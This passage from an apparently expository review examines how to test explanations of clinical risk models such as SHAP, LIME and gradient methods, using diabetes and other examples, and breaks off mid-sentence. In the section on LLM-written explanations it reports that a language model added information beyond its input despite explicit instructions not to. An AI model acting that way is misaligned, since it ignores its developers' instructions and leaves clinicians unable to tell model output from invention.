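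### OpenXAI's results on the Pima data

OpenXAI also includes seven real datasets, one of them the Pima file. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and tested six explanation methods, along with a baseline that assigned importance at random. On the Pima data, the logistic regression classified 69% of the test women correctly and the neural network 78%. Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone in the file would be correct 65% of the time.

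For the logistic regression, they treated the model's weights as the correct explanation and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by weight. The neural network has no such weights, so they instead added small random changes to the inputs that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Two methods in the table are based on the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input.

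| Method | Rank correlation with the weights (logistic regression) | Change in probability (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 7.4 points |
| LIME | 0.986 | 7.4 points |
| Gradient times the patient's value | −0.047 | 7.0 points |
| SHAP | −0.047 | 5.6 points |
| Random | −0.076 | 3.4 points |

In the first column, SHAP looks no better than chance. But a model's weights are the same for every patient, whereas SHAP values also depend on how far the patient's inputs are from the reference. If a patient is exactly average on the input with the largest weight, SHAP correctly ranks that input last, and the comparison counts this as an error. Rawal and colleagues object that such comparisons reward giving every patient the same explanation.

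The gradient results support the objection. The gradient alone scored a perfect 1.000, and multiplying it by the patient's value reduced the score to −0.047, the same as SHAP's. The score is low because the test measures something different from what the method calculates, and the method's calculation may still be correct.

A different standard can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. SHAP did better than LIME in the heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who used the inputs' average contributions as the standard.

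The second column is fairer to SHAP because it doesn't depend on choosing a correct explanation in advance. SHAP scores better than the random baseline but worse than LIME. However, the random changes had a spread of 0.1 on inputs rescaled from 0 to 1, and LIME created its artificial patients with the same setting. The test and LIME therefore both concern small changes around the patient, whereas SHAP explains her difference from a reference. The results support using LIME or the gradient for questions about small changes, but they are much weaker evidence about which method best explains why a patient's risk is above average.

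### Repeating the explanation

An explanation is unreliable if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. A developer can check for this by generating the explanation again with a new random seed, as Patel did for LIME, and with a new sample of reference patients.

The effect of the reference sample is sometimes easy to estimate. Suppose a model adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each mg/dL of glucose, and glucose has a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL among the reference patients. The average of a random sample of 100 will typically miss the true average by about 30 / √100 = 3 mg/dL, which shifts glucose's share by 0.09. With 1,000 patients the shift is about 0.03. Either shift is small compared with a share of 1.2, but a display should not rank two inputs whose shares differ by 0.05 on the basis of 100 patients. Taking the reference patients from another clinic can shift the shares much more,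 and a larger sample would not correct that.

The developer can also check whether nearly identical patients get similar explanations. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each row and recorded the average and largest changes in the explanation. The largest change is useful because a small average can hide a few patients whose explanations are very unstable.

Some changes in an explanation are faithful to the model, however. In the invented formula, if a woman with a BMI of 34 has a glucose of 139 instead of 141, her predicted risk falls from 50% to 8.3%. Her SHAP shares fall from 2.0 to 0 for glucose and from 1.0 to 0.6 for BMI. The explanation accurately describes a jump in the model, so the jump needs fixing. To distinguish unfaithful changes from faithful ones, the developer should also record the model's outputs and look for patients whose explanation changed while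 their predicted risk stayed almost the same. OpenXAI does something similar by comparing only altered copies that keep the original prediction.

On OpenXAI's stability score for the Pima neural network, where lower is better, the gradient scored 4.4, SHAP 10.3, LIME 10.8 and the random baseline 11.9. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the inputs. The test altered the inputs by only about 0.001% of their range, so an explanation that shifts by 10% already gives a ratio of 10,000. The scores suggest that SHAP and LIME were noticeably noisy at the settings used (500 samples for SHAP and 1,000 for LIME), but two similar patients' charts would differ less than the scores imply.

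Explanations can also easily be stable without being faithful. A program that printed "glucose, BMI, age" for every patient would pass all these tests, whatever the model did.

### Predicting the output for other patients

If an explanation describes a model well, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do with other patients. Researchers test written explanations in a similar way, with a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain. Given an explanation for the invented patient, a reader could predict the model's log-odds for another woman by starting from the all-normal value of −3 and adding the shares that apply to her. The table shows these predictions for the SHAP shares (2.0, 1.0 and 0) and for the wrong explanation that includes blood pressure (1.4, 0.7 and 0.9).

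| Woman's high values | Risk from the formula | Predicted from SHAP | Predicted from the wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | 19.8% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| BMI only | 8.3% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Blood pressure only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Glucose and BMI | 50% | 50% | 28.9% |

For the first two women, the wrong explanation gives the better prediction. Its shares for glucose and BMI are too small to explain the original patient, but this happens to offset the missing extra term in women who have only one high value. Its large error is for the last woman, who differs from the original patient only in having normal blood pressure. If almost all the women at a clinic who have high glucose and obesity also have high blood pressure, a test on the clinic's patients will rarely include someone like her. The developer should look for patients for whom two explanations give different predictions,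 and add them to the test if necessary.

Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE that uses only real patients. It measures how well the few inputs that an explanation ranks highest can, on their own, predict the model's output across the dataset. This avoids creating impossible patients, but it reintroduces the problem of correlated inputs.

Of the 1,000 invented women in the earlier example, 400 have both high glucose and high BMI, 100 have only high glucose, 100 have only high BMI and 400 have neither. If a risk of 50% counts as a positive prediction, 80% of the 500 women with high glucose have one, so glucose predicts the model's result well. If high blood pressure occurs in 80% of women with a BMI of at least 30 and in 20% of the others, whatever their glucose, then 64% of the 500 women with high blood pressure have a positive prediction, compared with 40% of all the women. A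 test that took the majority result would therefore pass an explanation that named only blood pressure, although the formula never uses it. AXE is better suited to finding inputs that predict the model's output than to proving that the model used them.

### What an attribution leaves open

A doctor who sees a positive share for glucose may conclude that higher glucose would raise the predicted risk further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing. The result applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and other attribution methods with two properties. First, the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output for the reference data. Second, if the model adds a separate contribution from each input, an input's share depends only on its own contribution.

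Two invented models show how the problem arises. Each adds a glucose contribution to the log-odds, and the reference is a woman with a glucose of 100.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 160 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 170 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

For a patient with a glucose of 160, SHAP gives glucose a share of 2.0 in both models, because it compares only each model's output at 160 with its output at 100. If her glucose rose to 170, model A would raise her predicted risk and model B would lower it, but a doctor could not tell from the 2.0 which model was in use.

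The proof generalises this trick. One can fix any behaviour near the patient and then bend the model elsewhere until the share takes any chosen value. Suppose someone uses only the share to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising and a falling risk. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the lowest chances, over all the models allowed, of recognising each behaviour correctly. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both and does just as well.

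The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the patient's value, and at least one training patient in the reference data lies outside that neighbourhood. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem's exact wording does not cover boosted trees, because their outputs change in steps, but the same construction works for them.

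Because the theorem concerns the worst case, ordinary training might still produce models whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five small tabular datasets, including ones on wine and credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. For 20 test cases per network, they moved each numerical input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction raised the output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some datasets and no better on others. None of the data came from patients, so the size of the problem in a diabetes model has yet to be measured.

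The theorem limits what a reader can infer from SHAP's shares of a prediction, but it doesn't show that SHAP divides the prediction incorrectly. There are still ways to answer the doctor's question. In a linear model, attributions show how the output responds. For very small changes, the gradient gives the answer. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values. For example, they consider whether ten inputs together can move an output by more than 1% when their values change by 5%. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

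Testing one input at a time usually takes far fewer runs for a diabetes model with eight inputs. Trying 20 values of each input takes 160 runs per patient. If the model is made of trees, the developer can list every glucose cut-off and try one value in each range they create, which covers every output the model can give as that patient's glucose changes. A small graph of the results would show the doctor more about the effect of higher glucose than glucose's share does.

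*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail. In a clinic, an explanation might give one share to "body size" instead of separate shares to BMI and waist.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness

These tests are needed because accurate models do not always have faithful explanations. Pereira and colleagues examined this on 32 tabular datasets with 748 to 76,000 rows each. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and a simple replacement method to several types of model, then separated the cases that every model classified correctly from those that every model got wrong. Correct predictions did not consistently have better explanations. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset, including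 its complexity and how its inputs were distributed. A good faithfulness score on one hospital's data is therefore weak evidence that the explanations will be faithful on another's.

Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework*, similarly found that three types of neural network did not differ significantly in accuracy, but their explanations behaved differently. The networks predict high or low glucose in people with type 1 diabetes within the next 30 to 120 minutes. The study compared them at about 5.5 million prediction points from 736 people. One network, which used only recent glucose readings, had highly faithful and stable explanations. However, the test suited that network's way of handling time, so its score is hard to compare with the others'.

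Scores on patient data also depend on the model being explained. In OpenXAI's replacement test on the Pima women, changing the inputs that SHAP ranked highest moved the neural network's output by 5.6 percentage points, but the logistic regression's by only 1.5. Random rankings moved them by 3.4 and 1.3 points, so SHAP beat chance by about 2 points on the neural network and by almost nothing on the logistic regression. On the Framingham Heart Study, a set of 3,658 patient records with 15 inputs, the neural network's output moved by 7.3 points for SHAP, 8.8 for LIME and 4.7 for random rankings. Developers should report the random baseline next to any such score so that readers can see how far the explanation beat chance.

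### Correct Shapley values and correct reading

Some researchers offer the Shapley rules as evidence that an explanation is sound. Netayawijit and colleagues checked their SHAP values against four of these rules, including the rule that irrelevant inputs must get a share of 0. They describe a "formal expert review" and say that a program also confirmed that the values follow the rules.

Exact Shapley values satisfy these rules by definition, so the check mostly catches programming errors. It cannot show which reference to use, since the shares satisfy the rules whichever one the developer picks.

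The rules also don't cover how a clinician will read the chart. The study's chart for a high-risk patient shows +0.45 for glucose, +0.23 for BMI, +0.20 for blood pressure, +0.18 for age and +0.15 for insulin. The baseline is 0, and the shares add up to 1.21, as they should. On the log-odds scale, 1.21 corresponds to the 77% risk that the researchers report. Starting from the baseline, the +0.45 for glucose adds about 11 percentage points to the risk, but a doctor could easily take it to mean 45.

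The chart's baseline can also mislead doctors. It is set at log-odds of 0, a risk of 50%, probably because the researchers balanced the numbers of patients with and without diabetes for training. In the study, 35% of patients had diabetes, so a doctor who assumes that the chart starts from an average patient will misjudge how unusual this one is. The study also reports an average SHAP value of 2.34 for glucose, about five times the value for this high-risk patient, and does not explain the difference.

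Two or three endocrinologists (the paper gives both numbers) reviewed one overall chart and 20 individual ones. They judged whether the explanations were plausible, consistent with guidelines and similar across models, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not test whether the endocrinologists understood the numbers. They could have done so by asking each endocrinologist how far the predicted risk would fall if the patient's glucose were normal, then comparing the answers with the model's output.

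## Judging whether an explanation makes medical sense

Rerunning a model can show whether an explanation describes it correctly. Whether the model's behaviour makes medical sense is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on who is judging. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and bias, and recommends assessing it through user studies. Developers can also do some checks without a user study, by writing down the behaviour they would expect from medical knowledge and comparing it with the model's.

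### Directions and cut-offs

A clinician can use guidelines to list, for each input, whether risk should rise or fall as the input increases, along with any cut-offs. A second clinician can check the list independently. Comparing the list with the model's curves gives a count of matches and mismatches.

A doctor can easily misjudge a model's cut-off by comparing it with the wrong guideline value. Guidelines diagnose diabetes at a fasting glucose of 126, but the Pima data record two-hour glucose, for which prediabetes starts at 140. If a decision tree trained on these data splits glucose at 127, the closeness to 126 is no reason to trust the split. The split may still predict well, because risk rises continuously with glucose and a tree splits wherever this best separates the training patients. An unfamiliar cut-off is a weaker warning than a wrong direction, such as predicted risk falling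 as glucose rises.

A developer can test whether a model's predicted risk falls when an input gets worse. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* by changing one of a patient's inputs to the next-worse value in the data and keeping the rest fixed. For a diabetes model, the developer would raise each woman's glucose to the next higher value in the data and report how often her predicted risk fell and by how much. The size of the fall matters because tree-based models often have small, harmless dips.

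Abbas and colleagues tested a boosted model that predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. They used published risk systems to determine the expected direction of effect for seven inputs. The table shows four of them.

| Input made worse | Tests in which risk fell | Largest fall | Correlation between the input and its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive early cancer) | 90.2% | 20.2 points | −0.66 |
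| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 points | −0.85 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 points | +0.84 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 points | +0.78 |

The model's AUC and calibration did not reveal the reversal, but a plot of tumour stage against its SHAP values would have. Abbas and colleagues' statement that SHAP also missed it is true only of charts that rank inputs by the size of their shares. For the number of tumours, the correlation looked right, yet the risk fell in about one test in five, which a check of the average direction would have missed.

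Another, purely logical check is that a patient's predicted risk should never fall as the prediction period gets longer, because anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes models trained to predict diabetes over periods of one to ten years. For one patient, only logistic regression passed this check. A random forest, XGBoost and a neural network each predicted a lower risk for at least one longer period than for a shorter one.

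### Asking clinicians before they see the explanation

Guidelines don't cover every input, so developers also ask clinicians what they expect. They should ask before showing the explanation, because clinicians who have already seen it can usually think of a reason for what it shows.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians how an increase in each of a model's 23 inputs, with everything else fixed, would affect ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. They kept the inputs for which a majority expected the same direction of effect and discussed these with a specialist. Nine inputs ended up with an agreed direction.

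Clinicians can also rank inputs by importance. In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, three physicians scored each input's importance on a five-point scale. The researchers ranked the inputs by average score and compared this ranking with SHAP's. The comparison measures whether the inputs that most influence the model's predictions are also the ones the physicians consider most important.

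Before making that comparison, a developer needs to know whether the doctors agree with each other. Suppose three doctors rank five inputs for diabetes risk:

| Input | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| BMI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Family history | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Age | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Kendall's W measures their agreement, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings:

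W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of doctors, n is the number of inputs and S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total and the average total. The average total is 9, so S is 36 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 25 = 70, and W is 840 / 1,080, or 0.78. If SHAP ranks the inputs as glucose, BMI, age, family history and blood pressure, its rank correlation with the doctors' combined order is 0.90.

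The number of doctors needed depends on how much they agree. If two doctors' rankings correlate at r on average, the combined ranking of k doctors should correlate with a similar panel's at about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In this example r is 0.67, so three doctors give a correlation of 0.86. If r were only 0.3, three doctors would give 0.56, and it would take about ten to reach 0.8.

### Five clinicians and a rating scale

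Rating scales are quicker, but they measure impressions formed after seeing the explanation. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) is a typical example. Its models classified whether 233 patients at a Saudi hospital were in remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution then rated the SHAP explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

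| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The features fit established clinical knowledge | 4.60 |
| The ranking reflects clinical importance | 4.20 |
| The summary plot is easy to understand | 3.60 |
| The plot for one patient is clear | 3.80 |
| I would trust the model with these explanations | 4.00 |
| SHAP identifies risk factors that can be changed | 4.40 |
| I would use the tool as an additional aid | 4.00 |

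Only the first two statements concern plausibility. The others cover ease of reading, trust and usefulness, so the overall range of clinicians' ratings, 3.60 to 4.60, does not measure plausibility alone.

With five raters, one person can change the result. The published mean, spread and median for the summary plot fit only one set of ratings, four 4s and a 2. If the rater who gave the 2 had also given a 4, the mean would have been 4.00 instead of 3.60. A rough 95% range for the mean rating among similar clinicians is 2.5 to 4.7. Narrowing that range to 0.3 either side of the mean would take about 35 clinicians, and they should come from more than one hospital. Algeffari and colleagues call the ratings hypothesis-generating.

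One of the study's examples shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for an odd result. The model gave a patient a 24% chance of being in remission, and the researchers attribute this partly to "persisting hyperglycemia", citing an HbA1c of 5.5%. That value is below the prediabetes range, and the patient was taking no oral diabetes drugs. If 5.5% was the current value, the patient met the study's definition of remission unless he or she used insulin or had stopped medication within the past three months. The researchers should have investigated why a normal HbA1c made a negative contribution to the predicted chance of remission.

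The study reports no measure of agreement between the clinicians. For yes-or-no judgements by two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each judge the same 50 explanations and each call 45 of them plausible. They both call 41 plausible and one implausible, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each said "plausible" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. For scores on a five-point scale, researchers can use an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations. Both measures require each clinician to rate many explanations separately.

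It also helps to include deliberately wrong explanations, for example with the signs reversed or with another patient's shares. If doctors rate these as highly as the real ones, their ratings are little use for judging the explanations. Vallon and colleagues used a related design, in which six clinicians chose between SHAP charts from two models, one of which was constrained to follow the nine agreed directions. The more the two charts differed, the more often clinicians chose the constrained model's chart, with each unit of difference multiplying the odds by about 1.34. Only one clinician saw each of the 216 patients, so the study could not measure agreement between clinicians.

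Ratings also vary with the clinician's job. Orłowska (2024), in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, asked ten clinicians at an Italian hospital to compare three ways of explaining predictions about whether to admit patients with COVID-19. Those in infectious diseases preferred SHAP, while those in the emergency room liked SHAP and a small decision tree. Clinicians can also rate an explanation highly and still follow bad advice. In this study they followed the advice in 86% of cases, although only half of the predictions were correct.

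### "Glucose and BMI came first"

Many diabetes papers don't ask clinicians to judge the explanations and instead treat a familiar ranking of risk factors as validation. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* reports that glucose and BMI were the top two features in all five rounds of cross-validation, and presents this as confirming that the risk factors are robust. But any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their patients, so similar rankings are to be expected. Algeffari and colleagues likewise call SHAP "a model validation mechanism" because it ranked weight regain, BMI and HbA1c highly, even though current HbA1c is part of their definition of remission.

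Almost any competent model would produce such a ranking. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of thyroid nodules, found that the same six inputs ranked highest in logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. The top inputs were the same because all three models learned from the same strong predictors, just as most diabetes models learn from glucose.

An unfaithful explanation could also produce the expected ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate program learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Such a program can give sensible medical reasons regardless of what the risk model computed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about scores that reward plausibility, because they rely on prior knowledge, which is independent of the model.

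As an invented example, suppose the explanation ranks glucose and BMI highest in 95% of cases where it and the model are both sound, and in 90% of cases where either is flawed. A developer who was 50% confident that both were sound should become only 51% confident after seeing that ranking (95 / (95 + 90)). Without that ranking, the developer's confidence should fall to 33% (5 / (5 + 10)). The check is worth running because it catches some failures, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model and explanation are sound.

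### What to do when an explanation looks wrong

An implausible explanation has several possible causes, and the order in which a developer checks them matters. In an invented example, a boosted model gives a 58-year-old woman a 24% risk of developing diabetes. Her diastolic blood pressure is very high, at 112 mmHg, but its SHAP value is −0.6 compared with a pressure of 85 mmHg. Her doctor objects that high blood pressure should not lower her risk.

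The developer first tests whether the explanation is faithful by changing her blood pressure from 112 to 85 and running the model again. If her predicted risk stays at 24%, her blood pressure did not affect the prediction. The explanation method or its settings then need correcting, and the strange chart is no evidence against the model. If the risk rises to about 37%, as a share of −0.6 implies, the explanation is faithful and her blood pressure of 112 does lower the model's estimate of her risk.

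The developer should next check the data. Some staff may have entered the two blood pressure figures the wrong way round, so that a healthy reading of 112/70 became a diastolic pressure of 112. The developer can look for this error by searching for records in which the diastolic figure exceeds the systolic one. The developer should also count the women with such high diastolic values. If there are only 20, and three of them developed diabetes, the 95% range for their true risk is about 3% to 38%, and the apparent fall in risk could easily be due to chance.

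If the records are sound, a confounder may explain the pattern. A confounder is something linked to both the input and the outcome, such as treatment. Perhaps doctors sent most women with very high pressure to a diet and exercise programme, which also prevented diabetes. In that case the records might look like this:

| Diastolic pressure | Developed diabetes, in the programme | Developed diabetes, not in the programme | All women |
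|---|---|---|---|
| 90–109 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | 235 of 1,000 (23.5%) |
| 110 or more | 16 of 160 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

Overall, the risk falls from 23.5% to 15% as pressure rises. Among women outside the programme, it rises from 25% to 35%, although 14 cases are too few for a precise figure. A model without an input for the programme would learn the overall fall. Its prediction for a woman with high pressure would be about right if the clinic treats her in the same way, but much too low if she gets no help. A low score should therefore not be a reason to leave her out of the programme. Treated and untreated women may also differ in other ways, so the table supports the treatment explanation but does not prove it.

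The fall in risk might instead come from a subgroup. Severe hypertension in young adults more often has a specific cause, such as a narrowed kidney artery, that has little to do with weight or glucose. If the risk falls only among women under 35, the developer should let the effect of blood pressure vary with age, so that the model doesn't apply the young women's pattern to a 58-year-old patient.

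If none of these explanations fits, the pattern may be a real finding. It should appear again in patients from another hospital, preferably in a study designed to test it, before anyone acts on it.

A plausible explanation needs the same first test. Suppose the chart had given the woman's blood pressure a share of +0.6. Her doctor would not have objected, but replacing 112 with 85 would still have raised her predicted risk to 37%, and the chart would have hidden that pattern. Even if an explanation passes the test, the developer still needs to check the data, because a leaked insulin column can produce an explanation that is both faithful and plausible.

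### Making models agree with doctors

A developer can respond to an implausible explanation by changing either the explanation or the model, but changing only the explanation is hard to defend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, whereas an explanation built to be plausible is meant to persuade them. It concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Scoring explanations by plausibility creates the same problem, because it penalises an explanation method for accurately reporting a model's bad behaviour.

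Changing the model also changes its predictions. The usual method is a monotonicity constraint, a rule that the predicted risk may never fall as a chosen input rises while the others stay fixed. A program building boosted trees under this rule rejects any split that would violate the constraint.

The evidence suggests that sensible constraints reduce accuracy very little. Vallon and colleagues compared models with and without their nine constraints on data from 85,432 patients with prostate cancer. Both had an AUC of 0.77, but the unconstrained model's predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the cancer became more severe. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models were more accurate, because the rules partly made up for the lack of data. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge reduced performance. In the bladder cancer study, constraining seven inputs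 removed every reversal. The AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Constraints can also hide problems. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a model that rated patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest coma, as less likely to die than those with a score of 6. Its developers prevented this with a constraint, which they say guards against fitting noise, but they also call the pattern a realistic reflection of the training data. If the pattern was real, something about those patients or their records needed investigating. For instance, sedated patients can also score 3. Similarly, a constraint on asthma in the pneumonia project would have removed the clue that led researchers to suspect other inputs.

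*How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives an example closer to diabetes. In records of 299 patients with heart failure, an unconstrained additive model associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival. A version with monotonicity constraints removed these implausible associations, but that does not show whether they came from chance, treatment or how the hospital selected its patients.

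Constraining the bladder cancer model may not have removed the cause of its implausible explanation. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the least advanced stage and 28.4% at the next, so the reversal was in the data. Abbas and colleagues think this was because sicker patients received stronger treatment, but they could not test this directly. After they added the constraints, tumour stage fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance, and the model recovered its accuracy from the 11 unconstrained inputs. One of those recorded whether the patient had received an initial course of treatment, so the effects of treatment may still have shaped the predictions. The constrained model also passes the direction test automatically, so the test can no longer reveal a problem with the constrained inputs.

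Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with almost no effect for stage is safer than one with a reversed effect, because the reversed effect would fail wherever doctors assign treatment differently. That is reasonable, but their data could not confirm it. Both versions had an AUC of 0.721 on hospitals left out of training, and all the hospitals belonged to the same trial.

A developer should therefore fit the unconstrained model first, run the direction test and investigate each reversal before adding any constraint. The report on the final model should list the reversals and their suspected causes. In a diabetes model, a constraint on two-hour glucose is easy to justify because high glucose defines the disease. Insulin should stay unconstrained, since a high level can mean that the body is resisting insulin and a low level can mean that it is not producing enough. Before constraining blood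 pressure, the developer should find out how the clinic treated the patients with the highest readings.

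## Explanations written by language models

Charts of SHAP values are hard to read, so some developers have a language model write the explanation instead. In some systems, a separate risk model makes the prediction and the language model describes it. In others, such as Shao and colleagues' system, the language model makes the prediction itself from the patient's details and then explains it.

When a language model describes a separate risk model, a developer can check the description by running the risk model again. A language model's explanation of its own answer is harder to check, because nobody can read the calculation behind the answer. Both kinds of explanation usually sound medically sensible, since language models learn from large amounts of medical writing. A plausible explanation from a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of faithfulness than a plausible chart.

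### Describing another model's prediction

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a small language model explain predictions of death in intensive care. The predictions came from boosted trees built on the records of 2,353 stays. The language model received each patient's data from the first 24 hours and the predicted probability of death, but no SHAP values. The researchers could compare 14 of its explanations with SHAP.

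A program gave these 14 texts a mean plausibility of 0.671 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their mean agreement with SHAP was only 0.171. The agreement score is the number of inputs found in both the text and SHAP's top three, divided by the number found in either. For example, if a text names glucose, BMI and blood pressure, and SHAP's top three are glucose, BMI and age, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If they share only one input, it is 1/5, or 0.2. Half of the 14 texts named none of SHAP's top three inputs.

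The study's patient table lists 16 clinical variables. Picking three at random would score about 0.12 on average and miss all of SHAP's top three about half the time. This comparison is rough, because the texts may have named more or fewer than three factors, and a program had to match their wording to the model's inputs. But the 95% range for the texts' mean score of 0.171 is 0.075 to 0.279, which includes 0.12, so the study gives no clear evidence that the texts described the risk model better than chance.

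Zhu and colleagues also split the task into four steps, in which the language model interpreted the data, applied guidelines, weighed possible causes and then wrote the explanation. The score for using guidelines rose from 0.143 to 0.762, and plausibility rose slightly to 0.700. Agreement with SHAP fell to 0.077. With 14 cases, only the change in guideline use is clearly larger than chance would explain. The extra steps added medical knowledge to the text but gave the language model no new information about the risk model.

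*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its language model gets a list of the inputs with the largest SHAP values and the direction of each input's effect. It also gets the patient's measurements, clinical notes, a table of medical thresholds and related terms from a standard medical vocabulary.

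The generated explanations mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the SHAP weight, leaving out inputs with very small shares and some abstract inputs with no clinical name. They scored 0.793 for "sense-making", which is how well an explanation helps a clinician form a picture of the patient. A plain written list of the SHAP values scored 0.270.

### Why the two results differ

The main reason is that NEURON's language model received the attributions and the one in the intensive-care study did not. Without them, a language model can only guess from general medical knowledge which inputs mattered. Such guesses will often be right for a diabetes model, because glucose usually matters most, but they will miss anything unusual about the particular model.

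The studies also measured agreement in different ways. NEURON's coverage score doesn't penalise a text for naming inputs the model never used, so a text that mentioned every item on the chart would always get full coverage. In the invented example, a text that credits glucose, BMI and blood pressure covers 100% of the SHAP weight, even though blood pressure's share is 0. The overlap score in the intensive-care study would give the same text 2/3.

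No clinician scored the texts in either study. A program scored them in the intensive-care study, and a second language model scored NEURON's. The second model rated NEURON's texts much higher than the plain list of SHAP values for sense-making, but almost the same for faithfulness (0.761 against 0.753). The gap in sense-making may mean that prose is easier to follow than a list, or only that a language model gives higher scores to the kind of prose another one writes. The averages also come from 30 repetitions with the patient's data unchanged, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

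Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model added information that was not in its input, despite explicit instructions not to. They also told it not to mention SHAP or attributions. In one sample text, it attributes a patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. A doctor reading this text cannot tell which statements describe the risk model and which come from the notes, the thresholds or the language model's own knowledge. Labelling the source of each statement would solve this.

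### Checking a text claim by claim

A text can score well overall despite a serious error in one sentence, so it is safer to split it into separate claims and check each against the right source. Suppose a language model writes this about the invented patient: "Her risk is 50% because her two-hour glucose of 160 mg/dL is in the diabetes range and she has obesity. Her raised blood pressure adds to the risk. Losing weight would reduce it to 20%."

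| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her two-hour glucose is 160 mg/dL | Patient's record | Correct |
| 160 mg/dL is in the diabetes range | Diagnostic cut-offs | Wrong, it is in the prediabetes range |
| Her glucose raised the predicted risk | Run the model with a normal glucose | Correct, the risk falls to 8.3% |
| Obesity raised the predicted risk | Run the model with a BMI under 30 | Correct, the risk falls to 19.8% |
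| Blood pressure raised the predicted risk | Run the model with a normal pressure | Wrong, the risk stays at 50% |
| Losing weight would reduce her risk to 20% | Evidence from trials | Unsupported |

The error in the last claim is the most likely to be missed, because the model does give about 20% for a BMI under 30, but only as a hypothetical.

The developer also needs to check for omissions. This text leaves out the formula's extra term for the combination of high glucose and high BMI.

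A program can check values, thresholds and the direction of each effect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted an important input as fully reported only if the text gave its name, its value and the right direction. On average, 72% of these inputs passed, even though the inputs mentioned carried 94% of the SHAP weight. So a text can mention nearly everything that mattered and still omit or misstate many of the values and directions.

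Extracting claims from free text is error-prone, especially if another language model does it. A developer can avoid this problem for facts about the prediction by having an ordinary program fill in fixed sentences, such as "Compared with a woman whose results are normal, her glucose added 2.0 to the log-odds." The language model can then add background in a separate paragraph.

### Tying the text to a decision tree

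Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, use a decision tree to control what a language model writes. ReSS works as follows:

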